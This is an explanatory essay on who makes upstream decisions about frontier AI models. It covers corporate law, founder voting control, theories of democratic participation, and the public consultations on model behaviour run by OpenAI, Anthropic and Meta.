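# Who decides what frontier AI is built for, and whether the public can be given a binding say

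## What upstream decisions are, who makes them, and what "binding" means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies build such models, including Google (part of Alphabet), Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and several Chinese developers. Upstream decisions are choices made before a model exists or before its release. Long before anyone outside the company can use a model, the company's managers have decided to build it, chosen what it is for and set the pace of the work.

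Companies sometimes ask the public about their models. This is consultation if they keep the right to ignore the answers. For public input to be binding, the company must have to follow the public's decision, and someone outside the company must be able to enforce it. Whether the public could have binding input over upstream decisions depends on what those decisions are and who now has the legal right to make them.

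### From idea to release

Suppose the research staff at a company with a popular chatbot and a large stock of AI chips propose a new model. Before anyone outside the company uses it, management decides the following matters, in roughly this order.

1. Whether to train the model at all. Training means running vast amounts of data through a network and adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The same chips could serve existing customers instead.
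2. What the model is for. Suppose the staff want a model that can do most of an AI research engineer's job, so that the company can build later models faster. A model for reading medical scans would be a different project, with different winners and losers.
3. Which abilities to favour. The company pays for thousands of practice tasks in programming and very few in, say, teaching children to read. It also picks the tests by which it will judge progress.
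4. How much to spend. The sums are large enough to shape later choices, because a company that has bought the chips has a strong reason to use them. Alphabet's capital spending, for all its businesses together, reached $91.4 billion in 2025, up 74 per cent in a year, according to a data vendor's analysis, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).
5. What goes into the model's constitution, the company's written statement of how the model should behave and why. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. For the imagined model, one hard clause would cover requests to find security flaws in other people's software.
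6. Who may use it. The company can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to selected partners, sell access to it or publish the weights for anyone to download.
7. When to release it, after how much testing, and how soon to begin the next one. These dates together set the pace.

In practice, a company may sign for a data centre years before it knows what it will train there, and then has to find a purpose that justifies the spending.

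Of the seven decisions, access has drawn the most open debate. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes whether to publish a model's weights as a foundational decision for its developer, and stresses that publication cannot be undone, because users keep their copies and any flaws in them. It recommends that developers consider alternatives for the riskiest models, including democratic oversight of development decisions. The choice still lay with the developer in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release and offered it to some 50 vetted partners. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) accepts that this may have been the responsible course, but objects that one private firm made the decision alone, without public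 deliberation and without having to answer to anyone.

Decisions about purpose include whether to train a model, what to train it for, which abilities to favour and how much to spend. They determine what gets built and whom it serves. Decisions about behaviour, such as those in the constitution, govern how the finished model responds to requests. Two companies could adopt the same constitution while one built a model to automate research and the other built a model to read scans. Even if the public had written the whole constitution, it would have had no say in what either company built. The two kinds of decision sometimes overlap. A constitution that forbids a use can defeat the purpose behind it, and a model trained heavily in salesmanship will probably be pushy whatever its constitution contains. But a say over behaviour gives, at most, an indirect say over purpose.

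### The law that leaves these choices with management

Most American public companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board of directors, unless the statute or the corporation's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. The board appoints executives and leaves most decisions to them. At Alphabet, for example, the full board oversees the risks from business strategy and product innovation, while executives run the products. Stockholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as mergers. They can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, but most of these are requests, which the board may decline even when they pass.

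Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith and not for private gain. If they have met both duties, courts apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that the decision was proper, and do not ask whether it was wise. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, wrote a similar presumption into statute in 2025.

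*Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a 1968 Illinois appeals court case, shows how far this deference goes. A minority stockholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the team's president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights and play at night, as every other major-league team did. The stockholder alleged that Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood, and that the team was losing money as a result. The court dismissed the suit because the stockholder had shown no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest. It left the directors to decide what the product should be and whom it was for. A court would very likely treat a choice between a research model and a medical one the same way.

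The deference has a limit that matters to anyone who hopes a company will give power away. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a defensive measure that craigslist's controlling stockholders had justified as protecting the classified-advertising site's public-service culture. The court held that directors of an ordinary for-profit corporation may not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders. They can be generous if they can tie the generosity to the company's long-run value, which is usually easy. They would find it harder to defend giving the public a veto over the company's main product while admitting that the veto might cost stockholders a great deal.

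That constraint is looser for public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware introduced in 2013 and that both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted. *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (Alexander 2021) describes the form as widening corporate law's concern from stockholders to everyone with a stake in the company. The company names one or more public benefits in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter then requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

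It also gives those affected people no way to insist on it. The public benefit provisions create no duty from directors to them. Toward stockholders, directors satisfy the balancing requirement if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the public sees the report only if the charter or bylaws require publication or the company chooses to publish it.

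Stockholders may sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, where the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the lesser of 2 per cent and shares worth $2 million. For a company worth $500 billion, the threshold is therefore $10 billion of stock if it is unlisted and $2 million if it is listed. An ordinary corporation has no such minimum for suits that stockholders bring on its behalf, according to the legal textbook site OpenCasebook, so on this point the public benefit form makes it harder to sue.

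Suppose the imagined company is a public benefit corporation, and a programmer expects to lose her job because of its research model. The directors have to weigh her interests, but she cannot sue them if they fail to. A stockholder with enough shares can sue, but would have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or made a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve. The corporate form mainly protects directors who want to put a public purpose ahead of profit, and does little to compel directors who do not.

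### Who holds the votes

Control of a company depends largely on votes, because stockholders elect the board and the board has the authority. At three of the large American developers, one or two founders hold most of the votes. All three companies have shares that carry ten votes each, most of which the founders own, while the investing public can buy shares that carry one vote each.

Larry Page held 27.4 per cent of the votes at Alphabet on 6 April 2026 and Sergey Brin 25.3 per cent, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document sent to stockholders before the annual meeting. Together they hold 52.7 per cent, enough to carry or block almost anything put to a vote. At the meeting on 5 June, the board opposed all ten stockholder proposals that were voted on, and all ten failed. A proposal to move to one vote per share won 31.1 per cent. The vendor's analysis estimates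 that it won about 96 per cent if the shares that carry ten votes each are excluded, assuming all of those shares were voted with the board.

The founders' votes do not seem to be the only thing keeping Alphabet's investors from influencing its AI decisions. Four proposals on the same ballot dealt explicitly with AI, and none would have given stockholders a vote on which models to build. The most popular, a request for a report on how the company oversees the data it uses to train its models, won 12.2 per cent, or an estimated 38 per cent without the ten-vote shares, so it would have lost either way. The other three concerned water use, misinformation and the board's oversight of AI.

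Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, held a 60.8 per cent majority of the votes on 1 April 2026, according to the company's proxy statement (Meta, 2026). A stockholder proposal for a report about AI data won 10.2 per cent of the vote, and a proposal to end the two classes of shares won 26.5 per cent, according to *Meta AGM Results* in the newsletter corpgov.

Elon Musk has even more control over SpaceX. The rocket company acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk would have about 82 per cent of the votes after the sale. Holders of the shares that carry ten votes each also elect a majority of the board, voting as a separate class, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk controls those shares,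 and Fortune (2026) reported that fund overseers had protested in a letter that he can lose his job only by voting against himself.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ from the founder pattern. At Anthropic, a trust elects directors through its own class of shares, and OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation above it.

People can control a company without holding a majority of its votes. At Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, each ordinary share carries one vote. But the articles of association adopted for its 2014 stock listing gave the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers who choose their own new members, the exclusive right to nominate a simple majority of the board. If stockholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Removing the partnership's nomination right takes 95 per cent of the votes cast.

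Chinese developers also face review by the Cyberspace Administration of China before they release a model to the public. According to Stanger, the agency negotiates the real terms in private with a few leading companies. This gives the state influence over access and timing, but only after the company has chosen the model's purpose and spent the money.

### Participation, and the choice of questions

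In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on public involvement in its urban programmes, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". She objected that officials used the word "participation" for arrangements that gave residents very different amounts of power, and she ranked these arrangements on a ladder of eight rungs. She counted the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as no participation at all, because they aim to educate or "cure" the participants. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because people can hear and be heard, or even sit on an advisory board, but officials keep the right to decide. Real power starts at the sixth rung, partnership, where citizens negotiate with officials under rules that neither side can change alone. The top two rungs are delegated power, in which citizens hold the dominant say or a veto, and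 citizen control.

Consultation, as defined above, matches the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, and binding input begins around the sixth. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification and that the real world might need 150 rungs. A more serious limit here is that the ladder measures how much power people have over a decision, not how much the decision matters. If a company gave its users full control over the name of its next model, that would rank near the top of the ladder even though the decision would hardly matter to anyone.

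Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz addressed this problem in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). Political scientists of the time, most famously Robert Dahl, studied power in American cities by picking important disputes and recording who won. Bachrach and Baratz replied that this method captures only one face of power. The other is exercised earlier, when someone with influence limits public debate to questions that are harmless to him. Their example is a professor who objects to a university policy and resolves to raise it at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he expects to look disloyal or to find himself alone. No vote takes place, so a record of votes would show no exercise of power.

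Critics objected that an issue nobody raises is hard to study, since a researcher can always imagine one and blame its absence on the powerful. This objection has force in city politics but less for a frontier model, because the company has to settle every item on the list of seven, whether or not it says so in public, and an observer can check which items it opened to outsiders. If a company asks the public ten questions about the model's manners and none about its purpose, observers can see the omission. Stanger makes the related point that a company that creates its own oversight body also decides what that body may review.

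### The five questions

Five questions, put to any arrangement that claims to give the public a say, bring out both its strength and its reach.

Which decision does the power cover? The list of seven gives the possible answers, and the question matters because a power can be strong but cover only a minor matter. Who counts as the public? It might be a company's users, a country's voters, a group chosen by lot or the employees, and each choice leaves somebody out. What triggers the power? If it takes effect automatically, or when enough people sign a petition, the public doesn't need management's invitation to use it. Who can override the result? This includes anyone who can repeal the arrangement itself, because a company that can abolish a vote before the next one is due has given up little control. Who can enforce the result? Someone outside the company needs the legal standing to demand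 compliance, and a court or official must be able to order it. The people affected by a public benefit corporation lack that standing. Its directors must weigh their interests but owe them no duty, and only large stockholders can sue over the balance.

An arrangement is binding only if the company cannot set the result aside and an outsider can make it comply. How much that binding power matters depends on which decisions the arrangement covers, who its members are, and what triggers it.

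We can compare a survey in which the imagined company asks 10,000 users about its model's constitution with a zoning referendum. In the 1970s voters in Eastlake, Ohio, amended their city's charter so that any change of land use the council approved also needed 55 per cent of the vote in a referendum. The council agreed to let a developer build a block of flats on land zoned for light industry. The developer sued to have the new rule declared invalid, and while the case was pending the change failed to win the required 55 per cent. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976) the US Supreme Court upheld the referendum requirement.

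| Question | Company survey | Eastlake referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision does it cover? | The model's behaviour, on points the company selects | Any change of land use that the council has approved |
| Who counts as the public? | The users whom the company invites | The city's voters |
| What triggers the power? | The company's wish to ask | The council's approval, every time |
| Who can override it? | Management, without giving reasons | Not the council or the developer; voters can amend the charter, and state law and the courts set limits |
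| Who can enforce it? | Nobody | City officials, who refuse the permit, and the courts |

The survey may still do good if managers rewrite the constitution to match the answers, but they don't have to. The referendum is binding within narrow limits. Eastlake's voters could block the flats but could not order anything else built in their place. The people who would have lived in the flats had no vote unless they already lived in Eastlake.

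A company could turn its survey into something closer to the referendum. Delaware law lets a charter transfer a power from the board to someone else, so a charter could require a public panel's consent before any training run above a certain cost begins. But that requirement could be repealed, because the board can propose a charter amendment and a majority of the voting power can usually adopt it. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds that majority by himself, so he could elect a board willing to propose the repeal and then vote it through.

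## Arguments for and against a binding public say

Eastlake's voters could block the flats because the city's charter gave them power over land there. The public has no comparable vote on a frontier model, so anyone who wants such a vote has to argue for it.

1. People whose lives a decision affects should share in making it.
2. Decisions about which frontier models to build, for what purpose and how fast affect nearly everyone.
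3. A company's customers and stockholders cannot speak for everyone.
4. So a company lacks the standing to make these decisions alone.

Even if every step of the argument is correct, it does not settle who should share the decision with the company. Much of the dispute is about whether that should be a legislature, a regulator or a panel of citizens.

### Whether being affected earns a vote

Democratic theorists call the opening claim, that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, the all-affected principle. It explains why it is wrong for a government to pollute a river without asking the people downstream in the next country. Taken literally, though, the principle would also give a say to people who should not have one. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice will change all their lives, yet nobody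 thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Similarly, a new bakery may ruin the old one across the road, but the old bakery's owner gets no vote on whether the new one opens.

The principle is also circular, as the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, because who is affected depends on what gets decided. A model for reading scans would mainly affect patients and radiologists, while a model for automating research would affect programmers and perhaps everybody else. So nobody can draw up the list of voters until someone has chosen what to build. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for frontier AI is close to the whole world.

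Some theorists prefer a narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote only to people whom a decision coerces. Unlike a state, a software company mostly does not coerce people, so the public would get a say when a welfare agency uses a model to investigate claimants, but not when a company decides to train the model.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, take a position between the two. They borrow the political theorist Iris Marion Young's idea that one group dominates another when it sets the conditions of the other's life and the other has no power in return. They apply this to search engines and social media feeds, which many people can hardly avoid. Young's definition also helps distinguish the awkward examples. The old baker has some power in return, because she can lower her prices or open a shop across the road from someone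 else. The programmer from the previous section, who expects a research model to take her job, can refuse to buy it, but she cannot opt out of the labour market it changes and has no power over the company.

A sceptic will answer that power looms did the same to hand weavers, and few people now think the weavers should have had a veto. Societies have mostly dealt with such losses through legislation and compensation. This precedent weakens the case for a public vote inside the company, but people may still have a claim to some control, by other means, over changes they cannot escape. That claim is strongest for a model's purpose and the pace of development, and very weak for a model's name or price.

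### Whom the decisions affect, and who speaks for them

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, argue that AI has become infrastructure, like a utility or a school system. They list three marks of infrastructure: broad impact on society, an essential role in daily life, and a need for collective management. Good evidence supports the first two, since banks, employers and welfare offices all use AI to sort people. But whether AI needs collective management is the question in dispute, so that need cannot count as evidence that AI is infrastructure.

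Their examples also come mostly from deployment. A bank whose model turns down a loan applicant chose to use that model, and the law can deal with the bank. Upstream decisions affect people less directly but far more widely, because thousands of organisations build on the same few models. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that democratic governance is most valuable for decisions that affect a whole society. Many of a developer's decisions do not have such broad effects.

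Defenders of the market reply that customers already discipline companies, and they do on price and quality. But a rejected loan applicant is not the developer's customer, and people without money have little influence over what anyone sells. Buying a product also doesn't show whether the buyer wanted the company to build its successor. Most stockholders have little say either, because founders outvote them at three of the large developers. So neither group can speak for everyone. An elected government has a better claim to do so, at least within its borders, and the strongest critics of democratising AI base their argument on that claim.

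### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "democratising AI". *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that companies and scholars mean by it.

Democratising use means making AI cheap and easy for many people to use. Democratising development means helping more people build and modify AI, for example by publishing models or lending computing power. Democratising profits means spreading the money, for example through taxes or the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge that would bind a company to give away a share of its profits in any year when they passed a threshold such as 1 per cent of world output. Democratising governance means sharing influence over whether AI is built and used, how, and by whom.

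Democratic governance of AI can conflict with democratic use of it. A tool that finds new drugs can also find new poisons, and the people who need to operate it are mostly pharmaceutical researchers. If the public were asked to decide, it might well restrict access to the tool and share the medicines instead. Seger and colleagues therefore put governance first, arguing that wider access is good only if the people it affects would accept it. That ranking assumes a version of the all-affected principle, so it cannot be used to prove the principle. But it does show why a company that gives everyone its chatbot, or even its weights, has not given anyone a say in what it builds next.

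### Himmelreich's case against

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich accepts that AI needs democratic control. But he makes five objections to the call for more people to take part directly in more decisions, from design to deployment.

Himmelreich's most basic argument concerns legitimacy. An institution needs democratic authority if, for example, it coerces people or pervades their lives. He argues that AI never does this by itself. It works inside a police force, a ministry or a company that already has the power, so that body needs the authorisation. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a social network or a search engine is nothing without its algorithms, so there is no earlier institution to authorise. The reply fits frontier developers fairly well, since their power comes from their models, but it fits less well when a model harms someone through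 a bank or a ministry that uses it.

He also thinks new participatory bodies are redundant, because democracies already have legislatures, regulators and courts. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave large gaps. A law requiring AI companies to watermark their models' output, for example, does not mean that voters have agreed to replace translators with those models. They concede that, in principle, no further vote is needed where a legitimate law expressly permits or forbids something.

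The crux is probably how to interpret cases the law doesn't address. Legislatures deliberately leave most business decisions to businesses, and a defender of Himmelreich can treat that as a democratic choice. This argument is persuasive when legislators knew of an issue and left it alone, but much less so when a company planned a model in private and announced it when it was finished.

The third objection is that participation takes time, money and connections, which the people AI harms most tend to lack. A process meant to help them may instead amplify everyone else's views. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants and ask them to govern systems rather than help design them, which takes less unpaid expertise. They think it is unfair to ask people to take part when they cannot do so effectively.

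Himmelreich adds that broad participation is morally short-sighted and creates oversights of its own. For instance, a vote among today's users might neglect people not yet born. A parliament might do the same, although it usually works alongside courts and a bill of rights.

Finally, he argues that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it. Biased hiring software is a common example, and a majority may not mind the bias. Wielinga and Buijsman expect better results from a process that represents the affected groups effectively. But they base their case on the view that decision-makers owe affected people a serious hearing even when it improves nothing.

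Himmelreich would instead make government agencies and executives more democratic. *Power to the People?* (2022), a study of participatory methods, likewise leaves some decisions to law and democratic institutions, particularly where the state uses force. But existing agencies are an unreliable basis for this. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), American public bodies have become very good at documenting what communities tell them about AI, but they don't let it constrain what they do.

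In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, but they grant that democratisation may have real drawbacks. Himmelreich's objections seem strong against involving everyone in everything, but they have less force against a narrow power, such as a public body's right to refuse the largest training runs. If a legislature created that body, the body would be part of the system he wants to improve.

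### The "Right to AI" and the right to object

Mushkani and colleagues go further and propose a Right to AI, which would let communities help set AI's objectives, data practices and acceptable risks. They model it on the "right to the city" of Henri Lefebvre, the French theorist who argued in 1968 that residents, and not just planners and markets, should shape urban life. Because it is a claim to power, it is broader than a right to have an automated decision explained or corrected. They justify it by appealing to democratic legitimacy, justice for minorities whom training data represents badly, people's ability to form their own views when AI filters what they read, and the fact that the public produced much of the data.

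They adapt Arnstein's ladder into four tiers:

| Tier | What the public can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-based | Use the product and fill in surveys | The developer |
| Private organisation-led | Give feedback through channels the company runs | The company |
| Government-controlled | Take part in public consultations and rely on enforceable rules | Public agencies |
| Citizen-controlled | Run data trusts and sit in assemblies that oversee deployment and audits | Citizens, with specialists on technical matters |

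The ladder mixes up who holds power with how binding their decisions are. A statute in the government tier can bind a company, while the local AI councils that Mushkani and colleagues recommend would start as advisers and might gain authority later. Their nine case studies are also mostly small. In one, donors, volunteers, charities and staff designed an algorithm for allocating donations, and when researchers ran it on past data, it sent more to poorer areas than human staff had. This result is encouraging for bounded problems where the participants know the work, but none of the nine projects let the public choose what a frontier developer would build.

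All this assumes that a public body, given the power, could identify the public interest. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that any procedure can do so once and for all. The term has no agreed definition, except that it means more than private interest, and people on both sides of a dispute over, say, AI in political persuasion can sincerely invoke it. A poll finds the most popular answer, which may ignore a harm to a few people. A deliberating group may reach consensus because the organisers left contentious questions off the agenda.

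They conclude that people outside a company must be able to challenge its decisions, and to challenge them again as circumstances change. This requires the capacity to organise, independent sources of information, and some separation of powers so that the company does not judge its own case. Unlike a vote, a right to challenge lets outsiders force the company to reopen a decision but not make the decision themselves. It is binding only if someone other than the company rules on the challenge.

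### Practical objections

One objection to a binding public say is that most voters lack the expertise to judge a training run. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which discusses a public say over AI in public spaces, replies that residents should decide objectives, constraints and acceptable risks while experts work within those limits. This division of labour is harder to maintain for frontier AI, where the acceptable risk depends on technical facts that experts dispute. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) note that one can defend democratic control either because it gives better results or because rule by experts would be illegitimate even if its results were good. Evidence on how well lay people handle such questions comes mainly from citizens' assemblies, which a later section covers.

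One argument against a binding public say is that public decisions take months, and rivals may not wait. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* treats AI's speed as a reason to start deliberating early, because norms will have settled by default before a late debate begins. There is often more time than critics suppose, since companies commit to data centres years ahead. A standing rule about which projects need consent would also cause less delay than a new vote on each model.

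A binding public say is hard to reconcile with trade secrecy, because people cannot judge a project they know nothing about, and publishing a company's plans would reveal them to competitors. Drug regulators handle a similar problem by reviewing companies' data in confidence. A small public panel could review AI companies' plans the same way, but everyone else would have to trust the panel.

**Majorities that harm minorities.** The writer Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, fears a version of democracy in which everybody must live by the majority's values. Quadratic voting gives each person a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on one question uses *n*² credits, so a minority that cares intensely can outvote an indifferent majority. But as Cohen and Suzor observe, it does nothing to restrain a majority that is intensely hostile. Restraining such a majority takes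 rights that no vote can remove. If the public had only a veto, it could not impose a model on anyone, but a majority could still block one that a few patients badly needed.

If a few countries host the leading developers, voters in those countries would be deciding for billions of people elsewhere. Seger and colleagues note that existing democratic institutions operate within national borders, and suggest panels chosen by lot from the affected populations, possibly from the whole world. A global panel would come closer to including everyone affected, but no world court could make a company in California obey it. An American statute could be enforced but would exclude most of the people affected.

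### What people say they want

Surveys find that many Americans want more control over AI, but there is little agreement on whom to trust with it. In August 2024, 55 per cent of the 5,410 American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives. In June 2025, about six in ten of 5,023 adults said the same. In the 2024 survey, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. This distrust complicates the case for leaving the matter to companies or, as Himmelreich would, to better government.

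British respondents seem more willing to give the state a veto. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 and published the results in March 2025. Half did not feel represented in decisions about AI and how it affects their lives, and 88 per cent thought it important that government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. But stopping a harmful product comes late in the process, and people can want control over AI in their own lives without being interested in what a company trains next.

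In a 2019 experiment, which Wielinga and Buijsman discuss, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had groups divide goods with the help of an algorithm. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. They may have valued being heard, or they may have found that they could not improve on the result. Either way, these groups had the power to change the outcome, so the experiment is no evidence that a consultation a company may ignore would satisfy people equally well.

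## Public consultations run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each asked members of the public how AI systems should behave. The exercises ranged from small research grants to a survey in 19 countries. The company could decide what to do with the answers in every case, so the exercises count as consultation. Participants mostly discussed how chatbots should respond to people. No company let them decide whether to train a model, what to train it for or when to release it.

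### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI models. OpenAI set the question, and the teams chose their own methods and participants. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) reviewed many of these projects in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*. Some teams asked people to vote on statements, while others held debates in online chat rooms or ran focus groups. Language models sometimes led the discussion or summarised it. Many of the reviewed projects gave no explicit guidance on how to use the results.

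The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, objects that OpenAI's call for proposals was about how AI could improve democracy, not whether AI belonged in democracy at all. It also says the teams' work was purely advisory and had no connection to OpenAI's release decisions, and it compares the programme to market research. A programme for testing methods could hardly have governed releases in its first year, so the lack of power is a fairer criticism of what OpenAI did later, once it had methods to use.

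### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic went further in 2023 by training a model on what the public told it. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for large groups to make decisions about technology. Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI*, published that October, describes the exercise and the judgment calls behind it. A paper of the same title by Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), who came from both organisations, gives a fuller account.

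The exercise used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a second model picks the one that better fits a written principle. Many such choices produce a scoring system, and further training pushes the first model towards responses that score well. Changing the principles changes what the model learns, so the public's words can directly affect how it behaves.

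A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race because its tools did not track race. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and had also discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this screen, people had submitted off-topic or unintelligible statements. The screen kept the data usable, but it excluded many people who had taken no interest in AI and may still be affected by it.

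The website invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" It used Polis, an open-source platform on which participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could write one. Altogether they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

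The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements by itself, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything that a constitution could not put into effect, which left 275 statements. One of the removed statements would have kept AI away from people with criminal records. It concerned who may use a model, an upstream decision that the exercise did not cover.

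**Turning votes into principles.** Polis sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated chance that a member of each group agrees with it:

consensus score = (share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing)

If 95 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller one support a statement, nearly 80 per cent of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.475. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed slightly more than 85 per cent in each.

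*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal study, welcomes the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring reduces that danger because the larger group could not get a statement adopted if the smaller one rejected it. However, this protects only minorities that vote differently enough to form their own group. The researchers also chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy, so they could not report whether older participants, for example, had disagreed with the result.

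The consensus rule also left the public constitution without a position on conflicts between the common good and individual liberty. One statement would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another would have had it put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups. The model still has to respond when a user's question raises this conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

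Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions to the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts in the finished public version overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour to encourage more often than bad behaviour to avoid.

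Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, with the public model using the new constitution and the standard model using Anthropic's own. In the results below, higher scores are better, and the last two ratings come from people who chatted with both models.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge, per cent correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
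| School mathematics, per cent correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public model was about as capable as the standard one and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability and physical appearance, though Anthropic called the difference small. The standard model scored slightly better on harmlessness. Its lead was 22 points on a scale that works like chess ratings, which means it would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. The paper calls this gap only just statistically significant, whereas the company's earlier post had reported no significant difference.

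Some responses differed more visibly. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the standard model declined to answer. The public model was also more likely to avoid giving political opinions. Both results fit a constitution that stresses objectivity, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles. They also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic concluded was probably a mistake. Some of those prompts had little to do with what the public had asked for.

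The website had told participants that their rules were ones "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". The chatbot they instructed was a research model. When Anthropic published the results, the Claude that its customers used still ran on a constitution that employees had compiled, partly from outside documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic selected one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, and said when it released Claude 3 in March 2024 that it had added it to Claude's constitution.

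Huang and colleagues say that their method does not cover public input into a developer's organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision in February 2025, which the company attributed to outside feedback and its own research. The post also reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes another exercise that followed in August.

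OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, and each participant worked through between 5 and 20 of them. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible responses, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good response. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

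To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had one of its own models rank the same responses according to the Spec's rules. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. The Spec is often vague, so the ranking depends partly on which model applies it. OpenAI adds that this model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Spec's rules, which makes the figure weaker evidence of public support for the Spec.

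The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned them into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The public had the best chance of influencing default behaviour that users can change. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to provisions higher in the Spec's order of authority, which ranks rules that no user can override above these defaults.

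OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted, which mostly clarified an existing rule. The Spec had allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new version allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, under the same condition, and specifies that the rule applies to content about any politician, party or campaign.

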